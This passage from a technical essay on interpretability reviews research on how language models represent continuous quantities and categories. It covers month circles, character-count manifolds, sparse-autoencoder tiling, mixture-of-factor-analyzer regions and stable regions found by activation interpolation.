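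The circular order of the months can also arise without any points between them. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this symmetry produces the circular geometry in word embeddings, which are fixed vectors learned from such counts, and find that their predictions match the representations in large language models.

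A simplified version shows why. Put the counts for the twelve months in a matrix $C$ with $C_{ij} = f(i-j)$, where the index wraps around from December to January. Whatever the function $f$, the main patterns in such a matrix are waves around the calendar. If the slowest wave is the strongest, as it will be when neighbouring months appear together most often, the two most important coordinates of month $j$ are

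$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi j}{12}\right)$$

We derived this circle from twelve separate words, so seeing named items in a ring is weak evidence that a model has a continuous variable. However, Karkada and colleagues found that the geometry largely survives when they remove every sentence in which two months appear together. They prove that this robustness follows if a hidden variable controls the counts. For months, the obvious candidate for this variable is the time of year, which is continuous.

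### Counting characters in a line

A count can take many more values than a weekday, which makes it a better test of continuity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. In one prompt, lines have at most 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word should be "aluminum". The word doesn't fit, so the model correctly predicts a line break. To do this, it has to compute lengths from tokens, which don't come with a character count.

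This study uses a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, with 10 million latents. Ten of the latents track how many characters the line already contains. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at a time, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Plotted against the character count, their activations resemble the tuning curves of place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot.

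Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. These 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The ten latents reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near their decoder directions. A linear probe can predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 (1 would be perfect) even though the averages don't lie on a straight line, which is another reason not to infer the shape of a representation from a successful probe.

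To change the count that the model works with, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \mu_{\text{true}} + \mu_c$$

They did this on the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model predicted a line break. Deleting those dimensions had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break.

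The curve's shape is useful for comparing the count with the width of the line. On a straight line, a linear map can only stretch or shift the positions, but on a curve it can also turn them. Suppose counts and widths both lie on a circle, with angles $\theta_i$ and $\theta_k$. If an attention head rotates the count by a small angle $\epsilon$, its match with the width is

$$\cos(\theta_k - \theta_i - \epsilon)$$

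which is largest when the count is slightly below the width. Several heads in Claude do something like this, each with a different offset. One of them alone would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, but their combined output tells the two apart.

The result is a yes-or-no decision about whether to break the line. Late in the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. This boundary predicts real line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. Some late latents are active only if the next word is too long, so they resemble an explicit type, "word that doesn't fit". The model computes this category from two continuous quantities, and it doesn't correspond to any fixed threshold on the character count.

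### Two descriptions and the complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the ten latents and the curve describe the same object. One can describe the count by listing the active latents and their strengths or by giving a position on the curve. Likewise, one can describe an attention head as many interactions between pairs of latents or as a single rotation.

This equivalence depends on how strongly each latent is active. If two neighbouring latents were always active and all ranges were equally wide, nine pairs would cover 150 counts, or about 17 counts per pair. That range is longer than the word "aluminum", so the model often could not determine whether the word fits if it used only which latents are active. The curve is therefore equivalent to a set of graded latents, but much less so to a set of on/off types.

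The description in terms of latents is true, but it breaks a simple object into many pieces, which the researchers call a complexity tax. The description as a curve requires someone to know which quantity to look for. The researchers found the curve through the latents. They had first tried to find the mechanism with probes alone and made little progress, partly because they didn't know that the model keeps the character count and the line width separate.

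Dictionaries of different sizes had count latents with very similar ranges, and Gurnee and colleagues consider this division "in some sense canonical". They suspect that the start of the line anchors the first latent and thereby the others. There was some splitting, as three latents covered roughly 20 to 45 characters but responded differently to line width. The result eases Michaud and colleagues' worry that manifolds will take up most of the latents in large dictionaries, and it is a real example of latents that recur reliably even though the quantity they represent is continuous.

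### The same experiment on open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on 1,000 web documents, with lines wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how often the models predicted a line break where one was due, how well a linear probe recovered the position from the best layer, and how much of the variance of the averages lay in three dimensions.

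| Model | Correct line breaks | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (four sizes) | 0.363 | 78.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 36.1% | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8% | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 93.9% |

Most of these models have a compact, ordered curve, usually in somewhat later layers than in Claude. SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B also contain latents that rise and fall with position, one peaking near 62 characters and another near 69. The automatic labels for these latents often missed this pattern. The smaller Pythia model has a slightly better probe score but gets far fewer line breaks right, so how strongly a model represents position is a poor guide to how well it uses that representation. T-Tech made no interventions, so the causal part of the original result is untested on these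 models.

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) tested whether other ordered quantities have the same geometry, using bracket depth, the indentation of Python code, positions in tables, and the size of numbers in Qwen3-4B and two sizes of Gemma 2. Only bracket depth and table columns gave a curve with more than 90% of the variance in one dimension in all three models. Indentation needed two or three dimensions. Number size needed four or five and showed no clear order, and none of the 20 SAE latents that varied most with it rose or fell steadily.

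Bracket depth appears to be only partly continuous. In the smaller Gemma model, depth 0 has its own direction, while depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. Two clusters would produce the same result, since all the variance would lie along the line between them. The model may mostly distinguish "inside brackets" from "outside brackets", which would be a type. Several latents that seemed to serve more than one of the tasks also detected the value 0, possibly marking the beginning of a structure.

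Most of these curves consist of averages, which can look continuous even when individual activations aren't. If every token sat at one of two points, and the share at the second point rose steadily from 0 to 100% as the count went from 1 to 150, the 150 averages would form an evenly spaced line between the two points, although no token would lie between them. Bassi and Tomar acknowledge that averages can't show how individual tokens are distributed. They also replaced the three main dimensions for each quantity with values from another token. This reduced a probe's accuracy over 28 times as much as replacing random dimensions did, but they didn't check the model's behaviour.

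### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) provide the fullest account of how SAEs represent such curves, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. They distinguish two numbers of dimensions. A circle has one intrinsic dimension, because an angle specifies any point on it, but it takes two directions to span the plane in which it lies. They say that an SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed set of latents $S$, no larger than this second number $k$, reconstructs every point $x_m$ on it:

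$$\Big\lVert x_m - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x_m)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. The latents then act as coordinate axes, and no single latent corresponds to a place on the manifold.

The alternative is tiling, in which different latents cover different parts of the concept. Bhalla and colleagues call this shattering if the parts barely overlap, and dilution if many latents have overlapping ranges, so that several cover every part. A shattered weekday circle would have one latent per stretch and look like a list of types, while a diluted one would have perhaps dozens of latents, with several active for any mention of Tuesday.

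They prove that capture follows from low reconstruction error under certain conditions. Some $k$ latents must span exactly the space of the manifold, and no two decoder directions in the dictionary may be too similar. If $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two, the condition is

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

For a circle, this means a similarity below 1/3, and for a curve in six dimensions, such as the one representing character count in Claude, below 1/11. Real dictionaries are far from meeting these limits. When seven latents tile a circle, neighbouring ones have a similarity of 0.62, so the theorem excludes tiling almost by assumption.

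The theorem also assumes an idealised encoder that picks latents one by one and can give them negative coefficients. An ordinary SAE can use only positive coefficients, so two latents cover only the wedge between their directions, and a circle around the origin needs at least three. The theorem shows what is possible with a suitable dictionary, but it is little evidence of what training produces.

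### Forty-eight known manifolds

To test these ideas on data with a known answer, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 manifolds, six versions each of circles, spheres, doughnut surfaces, Möbius strips, rolled-up sheets, helices, flat discs and line segments. They placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 were active at a time.

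All three patterns appeared. When few latents were active, unrelated manifolds shared latents and each manifold was split among separate groups. At an intermediate number, small groups of latents came closest to capturing their manifolds. When many were active, the latents became redundant and less specific. The same data can therefore yield different kinds of latents, depending on how many the researcher allows to be active.

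According to the paper, capture was best with about four active latents, but the groups for different manifolds were easiest to separate with about 8 to 16. The second range seems easier to explain. Each manifold needs one to four directions, so spanning four manifolds takes about ten on average.

### Five SAE designs on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in real models. They trained SAEs of five designs (ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on concepts such as temperature, age, colour, years and weekdays. For each concept, they added latents in order of usefulness and measured how much of the concept's manifold they reconstructed. On average, reconstruction levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupies.

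Many of the latents for calendar years had smooth, overlapping tuning curves. Others responded to the last digit, so they became active once every ten years rather than over a single stretch, and others represented the decade. A latent for "years ending in 3" picks out a category that people recognise, and it has to combine with other latents to identify a year. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a companion article from Goodfire, where much of the research took place, describes a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the temperature line and another for extreme heat at the other. Someone who saw only these labels could mistake the two ends of a scale for two types.

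For the weekdays, they sampled points throughout the surrounding space and coloured each by its most active latent. There were latents for individual days, but the borders between them depended on the SAE. The TopK SAE divided the space by angle, while the L1 SAE divided it with straight cuts, so at least some of these borders come from the SAE rather than the model.

Comparing the SAEs with one another gave a similar result. Individual latents matched poorly, but the latents as a group arranged the points of a single manifold in much the same way in every SAE. Some of this agreement follows from good reconstruction alone, because every SAE is reconstructing the same manifold. Still, the result supports the explanation that SAEs learn different latents because there are many ways to divide one manifold.

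They also tested whether the model's output follows these shapes. They averaged the activations in each of 5 to 10 bins along a concept, then moved a prompt's activation from one average to the next in 5 to 10 small steps. For temperature, they tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning". For weekdays, they moved between the averages for different days, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities changed smoothly.

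This counts against a very sharp border between two days, since a jump in the logits would also cause a jump in the probabilities. But Bhalla and colleagues don't measure steepness or compare these paths with paths between unrelated words. Milder forms of near-discrete behaviour, such as basins that pull nearby points together, remain possible.

### Which latents share a manifold

If the meaning lies in groups of latents, researchers need a way to find the groups. Comparing decoder directions is unreliable, because latents that capture a manifold together can have perpendicular directions. Counting how often latents are active together can also mislead. Suppose 10% of all text is about the weather, and a cold latent and a heat latent are active only in that text. Each is active in 40% of it, and both are active in 10% of it. Over all text, they are active together about six times as often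 as chance would predict. Within weather text, they are active together less often than the 16% that chance would predict.

Bhalla and colleagues separate these effects with the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of active latents the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

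The number $h_i$ accounts for how often a latent is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to be active together given the activity of all the others, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. In the weather example, a general weather latent would explain why the other two are active in the same texts, and the coupling between those two would be negative.

The signs then show how a group of latents represents a manifold. To summarise them, one can count each positive coupling as $+1$ and each negative one as $-1$ and take the average:

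| Pattern | Size of the group | Couplings within the group | Average sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the dimension of the manifold's space | Positive | Near +1 |
| Shattering | Much larger | Negative | Near −1 |
| Dilution | Much larger | Mixed | Near 0 |

In a small test with nine latents for colours, weekdays and temperature, Ising couplings and a simpler measure of conditional co-activation grouped the latents correctly, while decoder similarity did not. On a full dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a group nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround because latents with mixed roles blur the groups.

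The method also cannot distinguish discrete types from a shattered continuum. Seven latents that each stand for a discrete weekday would exclude one another, so all 21 couplings would be negative and the average would be −1. A shattered continuum gives the same result. Negative couplings show that latents belong to one set of alternatives, but other evidence is needed to determine whether anything lies between the members of that set.

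### From temperatures to types

Temperature, age and years are continuous, or nearly so, so representing similar values close together, such as 20 and 21 degrees, can help a model predict text about them. Researchers chose these concepts because they vary continuously, so finding that models represent them as curves doesn't make it likely that models also represent "plural noun" or "string variable" as a curve.

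Weekdays are the more useful case because there are only seven. It is well established that models arrange them in a circle and that this circle plays a causal role in answering calendar questions. It is less clear that the model represents days as a continuum. In ordinary text, the days form separate clusters, and the points between them come from phrases about the time of day, which is continuous. Every prompt in Llama's weekday data also gave both a day and a time. The model could well have seven types whose positions reflect their order, with the hour shifting each point slightly.

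Ordered concepts don't always form curves in activation space. Bracket depth, for example, looked almost binary in one model, and number size had no orderly shape.

### Categories without an order

For categories such as dog breeds or fruits, the symmetry that Karkada and colleagues describe suggests a different shape. If every pair of breeds appears together equally often, the matrix of counts has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. All its patterns apart from the constant one are then equally strong, so no plane stands out as it does for months. The best arrangement puts the breeds at equal distances from one another, at the corners of a simplex (a triangle for three breeds, a tetrahedron for four), so no path runs through them in a natural order.

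This fits what Park and colleagues found for nouns and verbs at the last step of Gemma-2B, though polytopes appear easily in high-dimensional spaces. None of the studies described here includes an intervention on these shapes comparable to the weekday one. A search for irreducible features can also easily miss unordered categories, because the definition classes a representation with one axis per breed as reducible.

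Real categories will rarely be so symmetrical. Breeds differ in size and countries lie next to one another, so a simplex may be stretched along a continuous quantity and still be a set of types. Bhalla and colleagues, for instance, describe the arrangement for geographical coordinates and their countries as a hierarchical tree.

Singular and plural are even harder to study with these methods, because two averages always lie on a line and have no order or curvature to measure. Researchers could still examine the space between them using borderline cases such as "police" and "scissors", much as "very late on Monday" was used to examine the space between weekdays.

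## Models that divide activation space into regions

A category can have borderline cases, as "plural noun" does with "police" and "scissors", and still occupy one definite region of a continuous space. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors based a theory of human concepts on this idea. Researchers have since tested whether categories in neural networks form regions of the kind he proposed, and have begun to decompose activations using regions instead of directions.

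### Natural categories as convex regions

In Gärdenfors's theory, people represent things as points in a conceptual space, where similar things lie close together. The space is made up of domains such as colour, shape and taste. A natural category is a convex region, meaning that everything between two members is also a member. In the definition that *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) uses, a set $C$ is convex if, for any $x$ and $y$ in $C$ and any $t$ from 0 to 1,

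$$(1-t)\,x + t\,y \in C$$

The region of red shades is convex, meaning that if two shades are red, so is every shade on the line between them. A crescent-shaped region would not be convex, because the line between its tips runs outside it.

Gärdenfors's evidence includes the way people divide up colours, and he argues that convex regions are easier to learn. *Spaces in the Brain* connects convex regions to prototype theory, which holds that some members of a category are more typical than others. Some points in a convex region are more central than others, so typicality can vary by degree even if membership is all-or-nothing. Assigning every point to the nearest of several prototypes also always gives convex regions. The points closer to prototype $p$ than to prototype $q$ lie on one side of a flat cut, and the region for $p$ is convex because it contains exactly the points on $p$'s side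 of every such cut.

The theory also distinguishes properties from concepts. *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the property "red" is a region in the colour domain alone, whereas the concept "apple" combines regions in the colour, shape and taste domains and gives each domain a weight.

Convexity alone is a weak requirement. A ReLU latent is active on a half-space, which is convex, so every ReLU latent meets the requirement, whether or not the latent matches anything in the model.

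### How convex the categories in neural networks are

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, tested Gärdenfors's idea on networks for images, speech, body movement, blood cells and text. The text model was RoBERTa, an early language model, and the categories were the topics of 20 online newsgroups. They trained a linear classifier on each network's last layer to give every input a predicted category. They then computed two scores for each layer:

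- Euclidean convexity: take two inputs from one category, place ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activations, and run each point through the remaining layers. The score is the share of points that the network still assigns to the category.
- Graph convexity: connect each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and find the shortest path between two members of a category. The score is the share of the points along the way that belong to the category. This version allows for curved spaces.

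Every graph score was well above the score for random labels, which was about 5% for the 20 newsgroups. Training the whole network on the labelled categories generally raised both scores.

But random labels are an easy baseline to beat. If a model represented temperature along a straight line and a researcher divided the line at 15 degrees, both halves would be convex even though the model has no boundary there. A better baseline would divide the space into arbitrary connected pieces. Also, the Euclidean score for the last layer is always 100%, because a linear classifier can only produce convex regions.

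The text results fit the idea of one region per category less well. Before fine-tuning, a topic's Euclidean convexity was a weak predictor of its graph convexity. Tětková and colleagues attribute this to topics made up of several disconnected parts.

*Peeking inside AI brains machines learn like us* (Jensen, 2025), an article from the researchers' university, says that the more convex the regions are, the better a model will learn a specialist task. The measured relationship is much weaker than this suggests. Across categories, the correlation between convexity before fine-tuning and recall afterwards was 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity. In the supplement to the later journal version, *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025), graph convexity explains 12% of the variance in recall for text and less than 1% for spoken digits.

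Other studies have applied the idea to vision. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, found that convexity correlates with how well a model's representations agree with human behaviour. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes the concepts of DINO, an image model, as convex regions built from extreme points that act as prototypes.

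### A region and an offset

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s, to find regions in the activation space of language models without labels. Factor analysis explains many correlated measurements by a few underlying factors. Each factor analyzer describes one flat subspace, and a mixture uses many of them for different parts of the space, so it can approximate a curved surface with flat pieces (*Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, 2012).

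The model treats each activation as if a two-step process had produced it. The process picks a region $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, and then picks a point in that region:

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the region's centre. The columns of $W_k$, called loadings, span its local subspace, and the coordinates $z$ give the offset from the centre within that subspace. The last term is noise, with a separate variance for each number in the activation. If $\Psi$ is the diagonal matrix of these variances, each region is a Gaussian cloud, and the density of all activations is

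$$p(x) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k), \qquad C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$$

Training adjusts the centres, loadings, noise and probabilities to make the real activations as likely as possible. For a given activation, Bayes' rule then gives the probability that it belongs to region $k$:

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)}$$

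The best estimate of its coordinates in that region is

$$\hat{z}_k = (I + W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} W_k)^{-1}\, W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} (x - \mu_k)$$

The region index $k$ is a discrete variable, so a region can serve as a type. All members of a region share a centre and a subspace, and their offsets give the differences between them. For example, the index of a weekday region could represent "weekday", and the offset could represent the particular day and hour. An SAE latent has only one number to represent both the type and the differences within it.

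In a numerical example, two equally common regions lie in a plane. Region A has its centre at (2, 1) and the loading (2, 0), so it stretches horizontally. Region B has its centre at (8, 1) and the loading (0, 2), so it stretches vertically. The noise variance is 1 in both directions, so A has a total variance of 5 horizontally and 1 vertically, and B has the reverse.

The point (5.5, 1) is 3.5 from A's centre and 2.5 from B's. Dividing the squared distances by the horizontal variances gives $3.5^2/5 = 2.45$ for A and $2.5^2/1 = 6.25$ for B. The other terms cancel, so

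$$R_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(6.25 - 2.45)/2}} = 0.87$$

The point probably belongs to A, although B's centre is closer, because A extends in that direction. Its coordinate in A is 1.4, which places it at $(2, 1) + 1.4 \times (2, 0) = (4.8,\ 1)$, and the model treats the remaining 0.7 as noise. Moving the point horizontally changes the assignment:

| Point | Probability of region A |
|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 0.97 |
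| (5.5, 1) | 0.87 |
| (6, 1) | 0.60 |
| (6.5, 1) | 0.29 |
| (7, 1) | 0.12 |

In a real activation space, the change would usually be much more abrupt because small differences add up over thousands of dimensions. Suppose two regions have no loadings and their centres differ by only 0.2 standard deviations in each of the 2,304 dimensions of a Gemma 2 2B activation. The log-odds of the first region fall steadily from 46 to −46 along the straight line from its centre to the other, so its probability drops from 90% to 10% within about 5% of the path. An MFA can therefore assign nearly every activation to a single region even if the language model has no boundary there.

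### Regions for tokens and regions for themes

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs on 100 million activations each, three for each of two layers in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The three MFAs for each layer had about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten loadings per region. The researchers used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, to label a sample of the regions, based on 25 typical passages for each.

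Some regions are narrow, covering one word or pattern such as "in" or "National", while others cover a broad theme such as film genres. When the number of regions was increased, Gemma's became mostly narrow, but most of Llama's stayed broad even at 32,000 regions. Shafran and colleagues suggest that Gemma's activations cluster mainly by token and Llama's more by meaning, perhaps partly because the models normalise activations and compute attention differently.

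Neither kind of region is much like a grammatical type. A region for "National" is closer to a dictionary entry, and a region for film genres is a topic. One of Llama's regions comes closer to a type of entity, since moving an activation towards its centre promotes names such as Newark, Omaha and Honolulu. But these are all places in the United States, so the region is narrower than a general "city" type.

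Differences within a region can be as meaningful as the region's index. In Gemma, the index of one region identifies the word "developing", and the offset within that region seems to separate the word's uses. One loading promotes words for illnesses, another promotes words for countries, and a third promotes words from drug research.

However, the individual loadings are not natural units, because rotating the columns of $W_k$ within the subspace leaves the covariance unchanged. The data therefore determine the subspace but not its axes. Labels for the loadings are also less reliable than labels for the regions. Human annotators agreed perfectly on whether 29 regions were broad or narrow, but they agreed much less on whether 58 loadings captured meaning or form (a Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

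### The comparison with sparse autoencoders

Shafran and colleagues also broke down 50 activations with each method and judged whether the parts made sense in context. An MFA gives two main parts, the centre and the offset, while an SAE gives one part per active latent. If $v_i$ are the parts and $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of interpretable ones, the score is

$$\text{IF}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \lVert v_i \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

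MFAs averaged 0.96 and SAEs 0.29. On average, 75% of the active latents were not interpretable from the context.

The gap is large, but the two methods were tested differently. A latent passed if its published description related to the current token, so it could fail because the description was poor. An offset passed if the activation and its nearest neighbours in the region shared a concept that was absent or weaker among the most distant members. The score also gives more weight to longer vectors. The centre includes whatever all activations have in common, so it may well be much longer than the offset. With a centre of length 10 and an offset of length 3, an MFA would score 0.77 even if the offset meant nothing.

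An interpretable decomposition can also leave out much of the activation. The table gives the mean squared reconstruction error. K-means replaces each activation with the nearest of 32,000 centres and adds no offset.

| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1,000 regions | MFA, 8,000 regions | MFA, 32,000 regions | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
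| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

The largest MFA has lower error than the SAEs in two of these four layers, although Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs have the lower error in all settings. The MFA's win in layer 8 of Llama is doubtful because even k-means beats the SAE there by a wide margin, which suggests a problem with that SAE or with how it was applied. In the other three layers the results are fairly close, and the offset clearly helps, since the MFA's error is about a quarter to a third lower than that of k-means.

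### Finding and changing a variable

The localization tests measure whether a method can isolate one variable in the activations, so that replacing it changes the model's answer in the expected way. Three of the variables are an entity's continent, country and language. The fourth, in the multiple-choice test, is a pointer to the position of the correct answer.

In the table, PCA uses the directions of greatest variance. DBM uses labelled examples to learn which parts of the activation to replace, and DAS uses them to learn a subspace. Shafran and colleagues also used DBM to select the relevant parts of the MFA. Scores are percentages.

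| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
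| Llama 3.1 8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beats the SAE on all eight tasks and DBM on five. But it had an advantage over the SAE, because Shafran and colleagues trained new, small MFAs (25 to 250 regions) on the benchmark's own examples, while the SAEs were trained on general text.

When Shafran and colleagues used only the region centres in Gemma, the scores for continent, language and country barely changed (86, 64 and 59), but the score for answer position fell from 80 to 39. At first sight, the region index captures continent, language and country, which look like types, and only answer position needs the offset.

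But a single factor analyzer, with one centre and no region index, did just as well as the MFA on the three attributes. On answer position, it reached only about 35% in both models. So the regions are sufficient for the attributes but unnecessary, since positions in one continuous subspace work equally well. Several regions help with answer position, but their centres alone are not enough. The results do not show that the model relies on a discrete region index for any of the four variables.

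For steering, Shafran and colleagues moved the activation part of the way to a region's centre:

$$x_{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k$$

For SAEs, the researchers added a multiple of the latent's direction instead. They took 250 random regions or latents from each dictionary, had the model continue the words "I think that", and tried 15 strengths for each. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text matched the concept and how fluent it was. The final score combines the two ratings at the best strength.

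The median score for regions was roughly double that for SAE latents in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at layer 8. Regions also beat difference-in-means, which steers along the difference between the average activations for texts with and without a concept. Two other supervised methods, a learned direction called ReFT-r1 and telling the model to discuss the concept, scored higher than regions. Regions outscored SAEs because the text they produced matched the concept better, though it was somewhat less fluent.

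In a separate test on 100 regions in layer 18 of Gemma, moving towards the centre scored 0.24 on average, while adding the centre as if it were a direction scored 0.12. Centres therefore seem to work as locations, which supports the region picture. However, moving towards a centre also erases part of the original activation, and the scores come from the best of 15 strengths. The scores also don't show whether the output changes suddenly when the activation enters the region, as it should if later layers treat the region as a type.

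### Whether the regions are the model's own

An MFA returns as many regions as the researcher asks for, much as an SAE returns as many latents. On a circle with no gaps, each of $N$ regions with one loading would cover an arc of half-width $a = \pi/N$. The offset can follow the arc's direction but not its bulge, so the mean squared error is about

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sin 2a}{4a} - \left(\frac{\sin a}{a}\right)^2$$

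With seven regions the error is 0.0009, close to the error of 70 latents used one at a time. Regions cover a curve with far fewer pieces than latents do, but the pieces are just as arbitrary.

The number of regions is also unsettled in practice. In three of the four layers, the reconstruction error was still falling at 32,000 regions, though more slowly. Adding regions didn't consistently improve steering. An MFA assigns a probability to every activation, which allows a test that isn't possible with an ordinary SAE. If the activations form a fixed number of clusters, the probability the model assigns to new activations should stop improving once it has enough regions. Shafran and colleagues don't report this comparison for their three MFA sizes.

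They also do not match regions between training runs, as researchers have done for SAE latents, but they did compare three ways of choosing the starting centres. The average distance between the final centres was 144 when training began from random activations, 108 from k-means, and 72 from random vectors. Starting from random vectors usually gave poor solutions, but the other two methods also differed from each other in how far apart they spread the regions. Runs that all begin with k-means might produce more similar regions, though some of that similarity could come from the shared starting method.

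Categories often span several regions. For 670 regions from the MFAs with 8,000 regions, GPT-5-mini judged whether each region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, at least two in 36%, and all three in 20%. In one group, separate regions for feelings such as happiness and surprise together cover "emotions". This resembles the way many latents tile a manifold, and it means that a single region's index can't represent the whole category. The study doesn't include a comparison with randomly chosen regions, so it is hard to tell how many of these matches come from lenient judging.

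Grammatical types are a further problem because they cut across themes. "Kidneys", "casinos" and "countries" are all plural nouns, but by theme they belong with organs, venues and places. An MFA assumes that each activation comes from one region, so giving each combination of ten independent yes-or-no properties its own region would take 1,024 regions, whereas the direction model needs only ten directions. Gärdenfors avoids this by using a separate region in each domain, so that an apple can be both red and round, but an MFA has no domains.

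If the model represents plurality consistently, plurality may appear in the offsets as a similar direction inside many noun regions. One could test this by finding the direction from singular to plural in some regions and checking whether it separates singular from plural nouns in others. Shafran and colleagues didn't test their regions against grammatical labels or data types in code. A shared direction would favour the direction model for grammatical number, even if regions describe topics well, but it wouldn't show whether number is discrete or graded along that direction.

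## Interventions: whether outputs change abruptly or gradually

SAEs and mixtures of regions produce borders in any activation space, so the borders that matter for types are those where the model's output changes abruptly. Researchers look for them with versions of the interpolation test described for "dog" and "dogs". They change an activation in small steps, run the remaining layers after each step, and check whether the output changes steadily or stays nearly constant except for one short range where it changes sharply.

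### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, ran this experiment on small open models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families. They took two prompts, A and B, and recorded the activations $x_A$ and $x_B$ at the last token after the first layer. Then they put mixtures of the two into the run on prompt A and measured

$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(x_A) - F(x_A + \alpha(x_B - x_A)) \rVert$$

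where $F$ is the last layer's activation at the same token. They divided the result by $d(1)$, so that every curve ends at 1.

For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in", the curve was flat, jumped, then flattened again. For two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it was almost straight. In the pairs with a jump, the logits of the top predictions changed much as the distance did, so the conversion to probabilities doesn't explain the jump.

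The median curve for 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages also had a steep middle. The middle was steeper in larger models and after longer training, and the curve was nearly straight in models with random weights, so training creates the boundaries. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches of the curve stable regions. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

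These stable regions are far larger than the flat-sided pieces described in "Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens". A path between two prompts usually crossed one boundary between stable regions, but hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer alone had different signs at its two ends. A gate is the number that controls how much an MLP neuron passes on. A change in a gate's sign is therefore poor evidence that the model has moved from one category to another.

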